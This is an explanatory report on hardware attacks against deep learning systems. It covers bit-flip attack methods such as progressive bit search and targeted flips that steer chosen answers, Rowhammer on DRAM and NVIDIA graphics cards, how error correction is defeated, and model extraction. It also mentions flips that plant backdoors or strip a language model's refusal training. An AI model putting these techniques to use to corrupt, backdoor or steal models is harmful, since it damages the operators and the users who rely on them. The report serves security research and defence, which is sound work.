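# Hardware attacks on deep learning systems: model corruption, model extraction, sensor spoofing and Sybil attacks

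## What is a hardware attack on a deep learning system?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends much more on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, than on rules a programmer wrote. A hardware attack on such a system exploits the physical equipment the network depends on. That equipment includes the memory chips that hold the weights, the processors that do the arithmetic, the sensors that supply the inputs and, for some models, the many devices that share the training. An attacker can make the network give wrong answers, slow it down or steal it, even if the code has no bugs and the training data were clean.

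Research on hardware attacks on deep learning systems is recent. In *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (2021), Xu, Arafin and Qu listed six goals that a hardware attacker might have. They credit a 2017 paper as the first to address where in a network to inject a fault. The six goals are easier to understand once you know what the hardware does during a single prediction.

### From sensor to output

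A car can use a camera and a deep learning system to detect pedestrians. Xu and colleagues marked example attacks on YOLO, a detector of this general kind. YOLO takes an image of 448 by 448 pixels, passes it through 24 layers that pick out visual patterns, and ends with two layers that turn those patterns into labelled objects. Before any of this happens, the camera's chip turns light into numbers. An attacker can interfere at this first step by shining a laser into the lens, and can do much the same to other sensors with sound or radio waves. The rest of the system may then process false numbers even though it is working correctly.

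The numbers then go to the host, an ordinary computer with a central processor, an operating system and its own memory. The host prepares the image, loads the model and sends the heavy arithmetic to an accelerator. An attacker who controls the host's software or firmware (the low-level code built into its components) can tamper with the input, the model or the result.

The accelerator is usually a graphics card, or GPU. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, millions or billions of times over, and most of these sums do not depend on one another. A central processor computes only a few at a time. Engineers first designed GPUs to compute many pixels at once, so GPUs have thousands of small arithmetic units that run in parallel. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job. GPUs bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue, according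 to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), and NVIDIA alone is projected to hold 70–75% of the market through the decade. A weakness in one family of its cards can therefore affect many systems.

An attacker can cause arithmetic errors in an accelerator by disturbing its clock or supply voltage, and can learn something about the computation by measuring its power draw or radio emissions. Attackers can also target the link between the host computer and the accelerator card. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) describes the Hermes attack, which used physical access to this link to rebuild a complete model from its unencrypted traffic.

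A language model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, or about 1.1 trillion bits. That is far too much for the fast memory on the accelerator chip itself. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq built large chips filled with such memory, but language models soon became too large for them, according to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). So the weights are kept in DRAM, the main working memory of computers and graphics cards, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. Data-centre accelerators use stacks of DRAM mounted right beside the processor, while many workstation cards use separate DRAM chips of a type called GDDR6.

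A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the hardware reads the weights from memory again for each token. In an example from *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), the hardware reads all 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion weights to produce a single token, along with less than 1.4 gigabytes of other data. Models that split their weights among many "experts" use only some of them for each token. An attacker can try to steal the weights by reading this traffic, or corrupt them with an attack such as Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of DRAM by activating nearby rows very many times.

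A flipped bit can do lasting harm because a finished model does not update its weights while it answers questions. One corrupted weight can affect every later request unless something detects it, whereas a model still in training keeps updating its weights and can often recover (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*).

The result then travels back through the host to whatever uses it, such as a braking system or a person at a screen. A Sybil attack happens earlier, during training. If many devices trained the model together, an attacker may have joined under many false identities and corrupted the weights before they were loaded into memory.

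### Six goals, and four of them here

The catalogue of Xu and colleagues runs as follows:

- Model corruption: changing the weights in memory so that the model fails at all its tasks.
- Backdoor insertion: changing the stored model so that it fails at only some of them.
- Model extraction: taking the model out of the device, either while it runs or by probing the storage that keeps it when the power is off.
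- Spoofing: corrupting the input data by altering the sensors or the surroundings.
- Information extraction: inferring facts about the model from physical side channels.
- Sybil attack: adding fake devices to a shared training scheme so that it produces an invalid model.

This report covers four of these: model corruption, model extraction, spoofing and the Sybil attack. Real attacks on weights can make a model fail completely or give only a few wrong answers, so "model corruption" here means any change to the stored weights or the running computation that makes a model give wrong outputs. "Sensor spoofing" is narrower than the catalogue's "spoofing" and means physically acting on a sensor to make it report something false.

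Hardware Trojans and side channels are out of scope. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip during its design or manufacture. A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing, power use or radiation, from which an observer can infer secrets.

Side-channel attacks are close to model extraction, and the literature does not separate the two consistently. This report classifies an attack as extraction if the attacker copies the weights from where the hardware stores or transmits them, and as a side-channel attack if the attacker infers them from signals such as the hardware's power draw. By this rule the Hermes attack is extraction, because the traffic it intercepts contains the model itself, although Chen and Babar classify it as a side-channel attack. BarraCUDA, which Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi discuss in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2025),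 is a side-channel attack because it recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA graphics cards. DeepSteal is harder to classify. According to *Securing AI Systems* (2025), it used Rowhammer bit flips to obtain part of a model's weights, so the attacker neither read the weights directly nor just passively observed the hardware.

Reading a model directly can yield an exact copy, while inferring it from side-channel signals usually yields less. An accelerator runs many arithmetic units at once, so their signals mix, and a model is far larger than a cryptographic key of 128 or 256 bits. Lee and colleagues observe that many side-channel attacks therefore recover only the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), not the individual weights. In much of machine-learning security, "model extraction" also means training an imitation on a model's answers to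 ordinary queries, which requires no hardware attack.

Sensor spoofing resembles attacks that use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network produce a wrong output. Chen and Babar cite a "dirty road patch" that misled an automated lane-centring system while looking harmless to the driver. The camera recorded the road and the patch correctly, but the network misinterpreted them. In a spoofing attack, the sensor data is already false when it reaches the network. Better training might make a network ignore the patch, but the network has no direct way to detect that an object in its sensor data was never there.

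### Levels of access

Someone with enough control over the machine can carry out almost any of these attacks, so a result means little unless the reader knows what access the attacker had at the start. Five starting points recur in the literature.

A remote user has no account on the machine but can send requests to the system or influence the data that reach it. This is the weakest position for an attacker, and there is correspondingly little evidence for hardware attacks from it. *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (2025) considers an attacker who manipulates what the devices in a shared training scheme observe, so that their updates repeatedly hit the same memory. The paper puts the average threshold for a bit flip at 240,000 activations. It estimates that one of four models would reach this threshold in one setting, and that three would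 in a setting with sparser updates. These estimates are based on update rates and don't demonstrate an attack on a working service.

A co-tenant is another customer whose programs run on the same physical machine or graphics card. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) considers a co-tenant attacker who has an ordinary account, cannot read or modify the weights, the serving code or anyone's prompts, and causes one bit flip in the card's memory. The attack works only if the card uses GDDR6 memory, untrusted customers share it without hardware partitions between them, and nothing catches the flip. The paper finds that all three conditions hold for two NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A6000 and A4000, which cloud providers offer with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory detect and repair a limited number of flips.

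An administrator has full control of the host, and so does an intruder who has compromised its firmware. A running model depends on a stack of "software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors, and I/O devices", according to a report by the security firm Eclypsium that Geller covers in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026). An attacker can alter the model from any of these layers. The management processor is a small separate computer on a server. NVIDIA describes how it can change boot settings and install firmware, in some cases while the main machine is off, and how a compromise of it can be difficult or even impossible to detect. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason for some caution about its estimate of the danger, but NVIDIA worked with the firm on a demonstration, as Garland reports in *Building Trusted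 AI Infrastructure* (2026).

A co-tenant can sometimes take control of the whole machine. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that two independent teams flipped bits in the memory of NVIDIA cards and used this to gain full control of the host's memory. The attack works only when the unit that restricts which memory a device can access is switched off on the host, as it is by default. An operator who has planned only for co-tenants who spy on others may therefore be unprepared for one with an administrator's powers.

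An attacker who physically holds the device can use the most direct methods, such as moving its memory chips to another machine before the charge in them fades, attaching probes to its wiring, or flipping bits with a laser. Mohammadi and colleagues note that smart cameras, drones and cars, unlike computers in a locked data centre, are used where strangers can reach them. Sensor spoofing doesn't require possession, because the attacker only needs to be close enough for the light, sound or radio signal to reach the sensor.

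Finally, an attacker can take part in shared training. In federated learning, many devices compute model updates from their own data and a server combines them, so an attacker can join with a device and send false updates without breaking into anything. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants to gain more influence over the combined update.

What an attacker knows is separate from where they attack from. In some of the most damaging bit-flip attacks, the attacker needs the model's full set of weights in advance to choose which bits to flip. This is a serious obstacle when the model is secret, but not when its developer has published the weights.

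Lee and colleagues group hardware attacks by the attacker's capabilities. Some attackers can reach only the components outside the accelerator chip, such as DRAM and the wires leading to it. Others can observe or disturb the chip itself, and a third group plants a Trojan during design or manufacture. This division is more useful for a chip designer, who must decide which circuits to protect. However, it puts a co-tenant who flips bits from a rented account in the same category as a thief who steals the memory chips. Lee and colleagues largely leave out compromised hosts, reasoning that an attacker with administrator rights can reach the data without attacking the accelerator. They focus on chips that run trained models, so they mostly exclude sensors and shared training.

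Their division shows a difference between attacks that grouping them by level of access hides. Some security analyses count memory stacked in the same package as the processor as trusted because it has no exposed wires to tap. That reasoning applies to eavesdropping on the wires, but it does not by itself rule out interference between neighbouring memory cells, which is how Rowhammer works.

### Do the results carry over to large networks?

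Xu and colleagues called security research on deep learning "underdeveloped" and noted that most hardware attacks had targeted primitive networks and small image collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They were therefore unsure whether the same attacks would work on deployed networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. The hardware also kept changing with each new generation of GPUs and TPUs. Far fewer studies covered defences than attacks.

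*JITterFlip* (2026) describes complete Rowhammer attacks on four large language models, each with a single flipped bit. The bit was in the host's memory, in code that controls the graphics card's work, and the attacker never touched the card's own memory. Some flips turned the output into gibberish, while others left every token of the answer unchanged but raised the time per request from about one second to between 76 and 107 seconds. To prepare the attack, the researchers had to map which memory cells would flip and then get the right piece of code placed in one of those cells.

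## Why can a few changed bits ruin a neural network?

A trained network stores each weight as a short string of bits, and some bits affect the weight's value far more than others. Flipping one bit may barely change a weight or may multiply it by tens of thousands. Most bits in a model are harmless to flip, so the damage depends far more on which bits flip than on how many.

### How a weight is stored

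Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. In the FP16 format, one bit gives the sign, five give the exponent (a power of two) and ten give the mantissa (the digits that the power of two multiplies). For sign s, exponent e and mantissa m, an ordinary value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e−15) × (1 + m/1024)

The weight 0.5 has sign 0, mantissa 0 and exponent 14 (01110 in binary), because 2^(14−15) = 0.5. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses this weight to compare three flips. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight to −0.5, and flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it to about 0.5005.

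Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Trained weights are nearly always between −2 and 2, and any weight in that range has a 0 in that position. Weights between 1 and 2 in size become infinity or an invalid number instead, which can crash the program.

Many operators save memory by quantising a model, which means rounding its weights to a coarser format such as 8-bit integers. These integers run from −128 to 127, and a shared scale converts them back into weights. A common scheme stores the largest weight in a layer as 127. The top bit, or sign bit, counts for −128, and the other seven count for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Flipping the sign bit therefore changes the stored integer by 128. A weight stored as 5 becomes −123, which is a large error but still within the range of the layer's other weights.

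| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | What the worst flip does to a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | Turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | Turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | Turns it into 32,768 |
| INT8 | 8-bit integer | Moves it by 128 steps, about the size of the layer's largest weight |

A bit flip in an integer adds a bounded error, while a flip in an exponent multiplies the value and so generally does more damage. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives this ranking but identifies an exception for the stored scale that integer weights share, because corrupting it changes every weight that uses it.

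### How one huge value spreads

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple function to the next layer. Suppose it has a thousand inputs of about 1 and weights no larger than 0.5. If one weight becomes 32,768, its product is far larger than the other 999 combined, and the neuron's output depends almost entirely on one input. That output is also far larger than the other inputs to the next layer, so it dominates the total of every neuron that receives it. Within a few layers, most of the network may be computing multiples of a single number, and the details that distinguished one image from another are lost.

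The function applied to each total partly determines whether the huge value gets through. The popular ReLU function replaces negative totals with zero, so it blocks a huge negative value but lets a huge positive one pass. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) replaced ReLU with a variant that lets negative values through, and the share of weights that a single bit flip could turn harmful rose from 50% to 99%.

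Language models rescale the numbers in each layer to a standard size. This doesn't remove the problem, because if one number is enormous, the rescaling shrinks all the others towards zero.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a single random flip spreads by counting the intermediate values in the network that changed by more than 10%. It compared flips in 8-bit weights with flips in the few small groups of numbers that quantised networks keep at higher precision, such as the biases, which are constants added to a neuron's total. In the image classifier ResNet-18, a typical flip in a weight changed 1% of the intermediate values and did not reduce accuracy. A typical flip in the high-precision numbers changed 54% of them and reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points. The biases are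 32-bit integers, so flipping the top bit changes a bias by about 2.1 billion steps.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Before 2019, the evidence suggested that neural networks tolerate memory errors well. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. They suspected that some errors do much more damage than the average, so they tested bit flips one at a time.

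They studied 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits cut the model's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. For eight small networks that read handwritten digits, they tried every bit of every weight. Doing the same for one large network would have taken an estimated 942 days, so for the five largest they flipped only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights. In every network except the one with the altered ReLU, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Most of the networks had at least one bit whose flip cut accuracy by over 90%.

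The direction of a bit flip mattered as much as its position. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues compared directions, every harmful flip went from 0 to 1. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent only shrinks a weight, and a network usually still works well without any single weight.

These results are compatible with the earlier evidence of tolerance because a vulnerable weight usually has only one dangerous bit among its 32. In VGG16, a large classifier, 42.1% of the sampled weights were vulnerable, but Hong and colleagues estimated that a random flip has only about a 1.3% chance of doing serious harm. An attacker can make many flips, however. In simulated blind Rowhammer attacks on VGG16, with up to 300 attempts in each run, an average of 15.6 runs out of 25 did serious harm. The results varied widely with the memory set-up, from 24 successful runs with one to only one with another.

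Later studies of language models show the same pattern of rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that each flipped a random three of every 10,000 weight bits in a small language model with 8-bit weights. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) ruined it. *RangeGuard* (2026) traces such failures in BF16 models to the exponent bits. Random errors in the sign and mantissa bits had little effect until the error rate reached one bit in 100,000, while errors in the exponent bits could be catastrophic at a rate of one in a trillion.

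Hong and colleagues also converted one of their digit-reading networks to 8-bit integers, and the share of vulnerable weights fell from 49% to zero. The conversion looked like a promising defence, but they tested only single bit flips on a very small network.

### Progressive bit search

An attacker who can flip several bits can choose them to work together. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, did this to quantised networks. Their version of ResNet-18 had 93 million weight bits, which allow more than 10^93 different sets of 13 flips. Since nobody could test them all, they developed a method called progressive bit search, which picks one flip at a time:

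1. Run a small batch of inputs through the network and compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Then compute the gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to lower the loss, and the attacker uses it to raise the loss.
2. Within each layer, rank the bits by gradient. A bit's gradient is the gradient of its weight multiplied by what the bit counts for, so the high bits of sensitive weights come out on top. Skip any bit that already has the more harmful value.
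3. Flip the top candidates in that layer, measure the loss that results, and restore them.
4. Compare the layers and keep the flip from the layer where the loss rose most.
5. Start again from the altered network, and stop when its accuracy is low enough.

The search tests flips in the third step because a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and flipping a high bit changes a weight by a large amount. It must recompute the gradients in each round because every flip changes how sensitive the network is to changes in the remaining weights.

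Thirteen flips chosen this way cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than random guessing. One hundred random flips lowered it by less than 1%. Storing weights as 8-bit integers therefore protects well against accidental flips, but much less against an attacker who can choose the bits.

### What the attacker must know

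To compute gradients, the attacker needs the network's structure, the exact value of every weight and a small sample of suitable inputs, but not the original training data. Abumandour and colleagues add that, in practice, each chosen bit must sit in a memory cell that can flip, and the weights must not change after the search. If the operator keeps training the model, the list of bits goes out of date.

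*Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) describes an attacker who identifies the model behind a service from a few exchanges, downloads its published weights and searches them at leisure for the bits to flip. Only the flipping has to happen on the victim's machine.

Bits found by searching a published model may also damage a different model built from it. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, chose bits in three public language models, then flipped the bits at the same positions in models that add vision to those language models, without searching again. One search method had picked 64 bits in Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights. Flipping any one of these bits at least halved the accuracy of all three vision models built on Llama-2-7B.

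Some newer attacks need less information. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a method that selects a handful of sign bits without input data or step-by-step search, although the attacker still needs the weights. Wang and colleagues tested 192 bits selected by this method, one at a time, across three language models, and only one reduced accuracy by a tenth or more. This is a harder test than the method was designed for, because it is meant to flip several bits together.

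CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, also works without knowledge of the weights. It targets the small high-precision groups described above and can use a flip in any of their bits. The attacker needs to know only the network's structure, which earlier researchers have recovered from side channels or from a model's answers. In simulations where every flip landed in the intended group, the attack reduced six image and audio classifiers and four language models to random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs. The median successful run took at most 24 flips. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weaker defence than the earlier attacks suggested, at least for models with up to 3.8 billion weights, the largest size tested.

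### How many flips break a language model?

Early experiments on language models gave conflicting results. One flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B, a model with 1.8 billion weights, and its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive stayed at 94%. Another attack, GenBFA, flipped three bits in Llama 3 8B and reduced its score to zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Guo and colleagues compare both in *SBFA* and attribute much of the difference to which bits were flipped.

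Guo and colleagues score each weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest change that one flip could make to it. They consider only flips that keep the weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, which avoids values so extreme that the program crashes and makes the damage harder to spot by looking for outliers. They then test the 100 best candidates. In each of seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, stored in BF16, a single chosen flip reduced accuracy to zero on both MMLU and the film reviews. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. These figures are the best of three searches, each checked on 100 questions, so they show that such bits exist but not how common they are.

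Wang and colleagues tested five search methods by flipping each method's top 64 bits, one at a time, in 8-bit versions of three models. On Mistral-7B, one method found 62 bits that each at least halved the accuracy on MMLU, while two other methods found one such bit each. On Gemma-2-2B, four of the five methods found no harmful bits, and the fifth found three that halved the accuracy.

In their results for Llama-2-7B, the accuracy figures understate the damage. With the most effective method, only one flip out of 64 halved the accuracy, and the other 63 cut it by between 10% and 50%. But the undamaged model scored only 47.1%, so even falling to pure guesswork would cut its accuracy by just 47%. On ordinary text, 61 of those flips made the model's predictions drastically worse. Many of them also made it give the same answer to most questions, often a blank or a line break. A single flip can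 ruin any of the three models, but how easily an attacker finds one depends heavily on the model and the search method.

Larger models are little safer from a well-chosen bit flip. Guo and colleagues searched four Qwen3 models in BF16 for bits that could each, when flipped, push a model below chance on MMLU. They found 53 in the model with 1.7 billion weights, 15 in the one with 4 billion, 38 in the one with 8 billion and 40 in the one with 14 billion. They checked only 100 candidates per round, so each model may have more such bits. The search took about 18 minutes for the largest model and 12 for the smallest on one data-centre graphics card.

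The number of flips needed to ruin a model depends somewhat on its number format. When Guo and colleagues could attack only the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and Gemma3-12B took five to seven. When they could also flip bits in the few parts that the software leaves in floating point, one flip was enough in every case. Abumandour and colleagues similarly found that quantisation protects most of a model but leaves a small part exposed.

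The ranking of the floating-point formats is less settled because it depends on the kind of fault. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) finds BF16 more fragile than FP16 when errors occur in a trained model's calculations, because BF16 has more exponent bits. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studied permanent faults in graphics cards during training and found FP16 more fragile than BF16, with an 8-bit floating-point format more resilient than both. Neither paper's experiments tested attacks that flip chosen bits in stored weights.

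### Steering particular answers

A model that prints gibberish soon attracts attention, so an attacker may prefer one that works normally except on a few chosen questions. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) changed their search for bits to flip so that it favours flips that make the desired wrong words more likely and penalises flips that hurt the model's performance on unrelated text.

Researchers tried to make each language model wrongly answer two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the world's highest mountain. Qwen3-8B needed three bit flips in BF16 and four in 8-bit form. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights needed seven in either format, and Llama 3.1 8B needed 14 in BF16 and 13 in 8-bit form. In this small sample, the number of flips depended more on the choice of model than on its size or format.

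Those tests used wrong answers that the models were already somewhat likely to give, such as William Henry Harrison, the ninth president. Making Qwen3-8B name him took one flip, while making it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese given name, took eight. The two questions together took four flips with plausible answers and 32 with arbitrary ones.

The side effects are harder to judge, because *TFL* compares several attacks without giving scores for the undamaged models. After the attack, the 8-bit Qwen3-8B still scored 81% on school mathematics problems and 48% on trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 36% on the trivia, compared with 61% after a different attack with 50 flips. The targeted flips probably destroyed much of Llama's general knowledge, so the attack was less stealthy on that model.

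Other flips leave the model running but make it waste computing time. *BitHydra* (2025) reports that one to four flips made models generate text up to the length limit on over 90% of prompts. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) aims to cause endless output in mixture-of-experts models by flipping bits in the router, which selects the experts that process each token. Flips can also weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

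### Flips in software and flips in memory

Most of these counts come from software experiments, in which researchers loaded a model, edited chosen bits and measured the result. Rakin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and the *SBFA* experiments all worked this way. This is a sound way to learn how fragile a network is, but it assumes that the attacker can flip any bit. Hong and colleagues went further by basing their simulated Rowhammer attacks on a database of flips recorded in 12 real memory set-ups.

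In the *TFL* experiments, Guo and colleagues searched for the bits in software and then set up Rowhammer on an older computer, where they found about 5.5 million bits that would flip. That computer had 8 gigabytes of memory, less than the 16 gigabytes that a model with eight billion weights takes up in BF16. They do not state which of their accuracy figures, if any, came from physical flips.

In real memory, only some cells will flip, and each usually flips in just one direction. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore searches only among bits that the victim's memory chips can flip. Later physical attacks have done more than lower accuracy. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* cites one that planted a backdoor with a single flip and another that removed a language model's refusals by flipping bits in a graphics card's memory.

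To measure how much the physical limits matter, Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory in which only one bit in 100 million could flip. Three earlier attacks, including progressive bit search and DeepHammer, never reduced any of the six models tested to random guessing, because the particular bits they needed were almost never available. CoarseHammer, which can use any bit in its target groups, succeeded in up to 84% of runs. The researchers also carried out the full attack on a real server with a standard Rowhammer defence built into its memory. The median accuracy of all ten models, including the four language models, fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing.

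## How can Rowhammer change a model in memory?

After choosing which bits to flip, an attacker must flip them in memory that belongs to someone else. A laser can do this, but only if the attacker has physical access to the chips. Rowhammer needs only a program that reads its own memory over and over. This flips bits in neighbouring memory that the program has no permission to write. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most practical way to inject faults into a deployed model. Until 2025, the published attacks on models targeted the main memory of ordinary computers. Since then, researchers have published five Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA graphics cards, and the latest gets past the error correction that NVIDIA recommended after the first.

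### Why activating one row disturbs the next

A DRAM chip arranges its cells in rows and groups the rows into banks. Each cell holds one bit as charge on a capacitor. Before a computer can read or write data in a row, the chip has to activate that row by putting a voltage on the wire that runs along it. This connects the row's cells to a buffer that senses their charge and restores it.

Switching that voltage creates a small electromagnetic disturbance, which makes the capacitors in nearby rows leak a little faster. Capacitors leak even without this disturbance, so the memory system refreshes every row at a fixed interval, typically 64 milliseconds in the DDR3 and DDR4 memory of ordinary computers. If a Rowhammer attacker activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell next to it loses so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value. The next refresh then writes the wrong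 value back to the cell. A given cell usually flips in only one direction, from 1 to 0 if it stores a 1 as a full capacitor, and from 0 to 1 if it stores a 1 as an empty one.

Older memory needed far more activations to flip a bit than newer memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) cite earlier measurements of 139,000 activations for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for the low-power memory in phones. The weakest cell they found in a graphics card with GDDR6 memory needed about 12,300.

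Chipmakers responded with a defence called Target Row Refresh. A circuit inside the memory chip detects rows that the computer activates unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. It can track only a limited number of rows, so an attacker can add decoy rows until the circuit misses the ones next to the target. Decoys use up activations, but an attacker can have enough to spare. On the card that Lin and colleagues studied, their program could activate rows in one bank about 393,000 times in each 23-millisecond refresh interval, which is 32 times the 12,300 activations needed for a flip.

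Giving every row its own activation counter would remove this weakness, because decoys could not displace another row's count. The DDR5 standard now includes this, but as of 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used it.

### What error correction can and cannot repair

When the computer reads a block of data, the common version of error-correcting code (ECC) corrects one flipped bit and detects two, using a method that Richard Hamming published in 1950.

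Each bit in a block has a position, numbered from 1 and written in binary. The memory controller combines the positions of all the bits that are 1 into a single binary number. Each digit of that number is 1 if an odd number of those positions have a 1 in that place, and 0 otherwise. When the controller stores the block, it sets a few extra check bits so that the number is zero. If bit 5 later flips, the number becomes 5, which is the position of the bit to repair.

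Suppose bits 3 and 5 both flip. The XOR of their positions, 0011 and 0101 in binary, is 0110, or 6. The controller would then "repair" bit 6, which was correct. One more check bit prevents this by recording whether the block should hold an odd or an even number of 1s. Two flips don't change whether that number is odd or even, so the controller can rule out a single flip and report an uncorrectable error.

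If bit 10 (1010) flips as well, the combination becomes 1100, or 12. The odd-or-even check fails with three flips, as it would with one, so the controller "repairs" bit 12, which was correct, and logs a successful correction. The block now has four wrong bits and the controller has raised no alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption.

ECC is therefore a good defence as long as flips are rare and scattered, because two will seldom occur in the same block.

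### Attacks on models in main memory

Hong and colleagues had simulated Rowhammer attacks on models using recorded bit flips. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan carried out the first complete attack on models in an ordinary computer's memory. They matched weight bits that would reduce accuracy if flipped to memory cells that Rowhammer could flip, moved the parts of the model containing those bits onto those cells, and then hammered. The attack reduced the accuracy of 12 network designs with quantised weights to the level of random guessing within minutes.

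Much of the work is getting the model into memory that contains weak cells. The operating system allocates memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, each large enough for 4,096 8-bit weights, and the attacker cannot directly choose where the victim's pages go. Instead, attackers occupy the memory that contains the weak cells and release it just before the victim's program requests memory, because the system tends to reuse recently released pages.

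Even when the right page is in the right place, hammering usually flips other cells there too. Roy and colleagues measured how much these extra flips matter for backdoor attacks, which make a network give a chosen wrong answer only when the input contains a trigger. Their trigger was a small patch in the corner of an image. They tested one DDR4 memory module from each of three makers, and hammering could flip bits in 7.1% of the pages on the SK Hynix module, 36.7% on the Micron module and 60.9% on the Samsung module. One module per maker is too few to rank the brands, but the results show that modules on sale can differ widely.

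The difference greatly affected an earlier attack, OneFlip, which is designed to flip just one bit in the whole model. Roy and colleagues ran it on ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 32-bit weights and a clean accuracy of 90.2%. It worked well on the SK Hynix module, where there were few unintended flips. Accuracy on normal images fell to 77.7% on the Micron module and 64.2% on the Samsung module, where the trigger worked on only 66.7% of images. The accuracy of VGG-16, a larger classifier, fell on all three modules, from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%. Drops this large make the backdoor easier to notice.

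In their own attack, Roy and colleagues map all the flips a module produces before they design the backdoor. For each promising page of the model, they try 20 candidate places in memory, apply every flip recorded there, and keep the place that most strengthens the backdoor without lowering accuracy too much. On all three modules, this brought the trigger's success rate to around 90% and kept normal accuracy above 83%. The attack required hammering between 18 and 130 pages.

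The flips account for only part of the 90%. On the Micron module, the trigger patch alone caused the chosen error in 49% of images with an unmodified 32-bit ResNet-20 and in 62% with the 8-bit version. The flips raised these rates to 90% and 95%. The attacker must also know the model's weights and have profiled the specific memory module that will hold them. The method therefore suits a long-running service on a fixed machine better than a cloud where jobs move between machines. Roy and colleagues did not test any language models.

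### GPUHammer: eight flips in a graphics card

Rowhammer was harder to carry out on graphics cards because NVIDIA does not publish how addresses map to rows, a single read takes about four times as long as on an ordinary processor, and the memory refreshes its rows more often. Lin and colleagues worked out the mapping from small differences in access times and compensated for the slow reads by issuing many in parallel. In July 2025 they announced GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card.

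The card was an RTX A6000, a workstation model with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, with ECC off. Hammering four of its memory banks for about 30 hours each produced only eight bit flips in total, but a single flip can ruin a model.

They demonstrated this on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. The undamaged networks classified between 56.7% and 80.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. After one flip, none exceeded 0.12%. That figure is based on each network's worst result from 50 attempts, each of which put a different weight on the weak cell. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a network's accuracy, and all 50 took about half an hour.

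Lin and colleagues did not search for sensitive weights. A 16-bit weight always starts at an even address, so a given weak cell always falls on the same bit of whichever weight is stored there. Two of the four cells they tried fell on the top exponent bit, where a flip multiplies the weight by 65,536. The other two fell in the mantissa and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. None of the eight weak cells matched the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did not seriously harm networks in that format. They expected that hammering more banks would produce suitable flips for those networks too.

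The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same card and their data to share a memory bank. It also relied on the victim's program using RAPIDS, a memory manager that immediately reuses memory released by another program, which makes it easy for the attacker to place the model's data on a weak cell. NVIDIA's standard allocator waits longer before reusing memory, and Lin and colleagues left attacks on it for later work.

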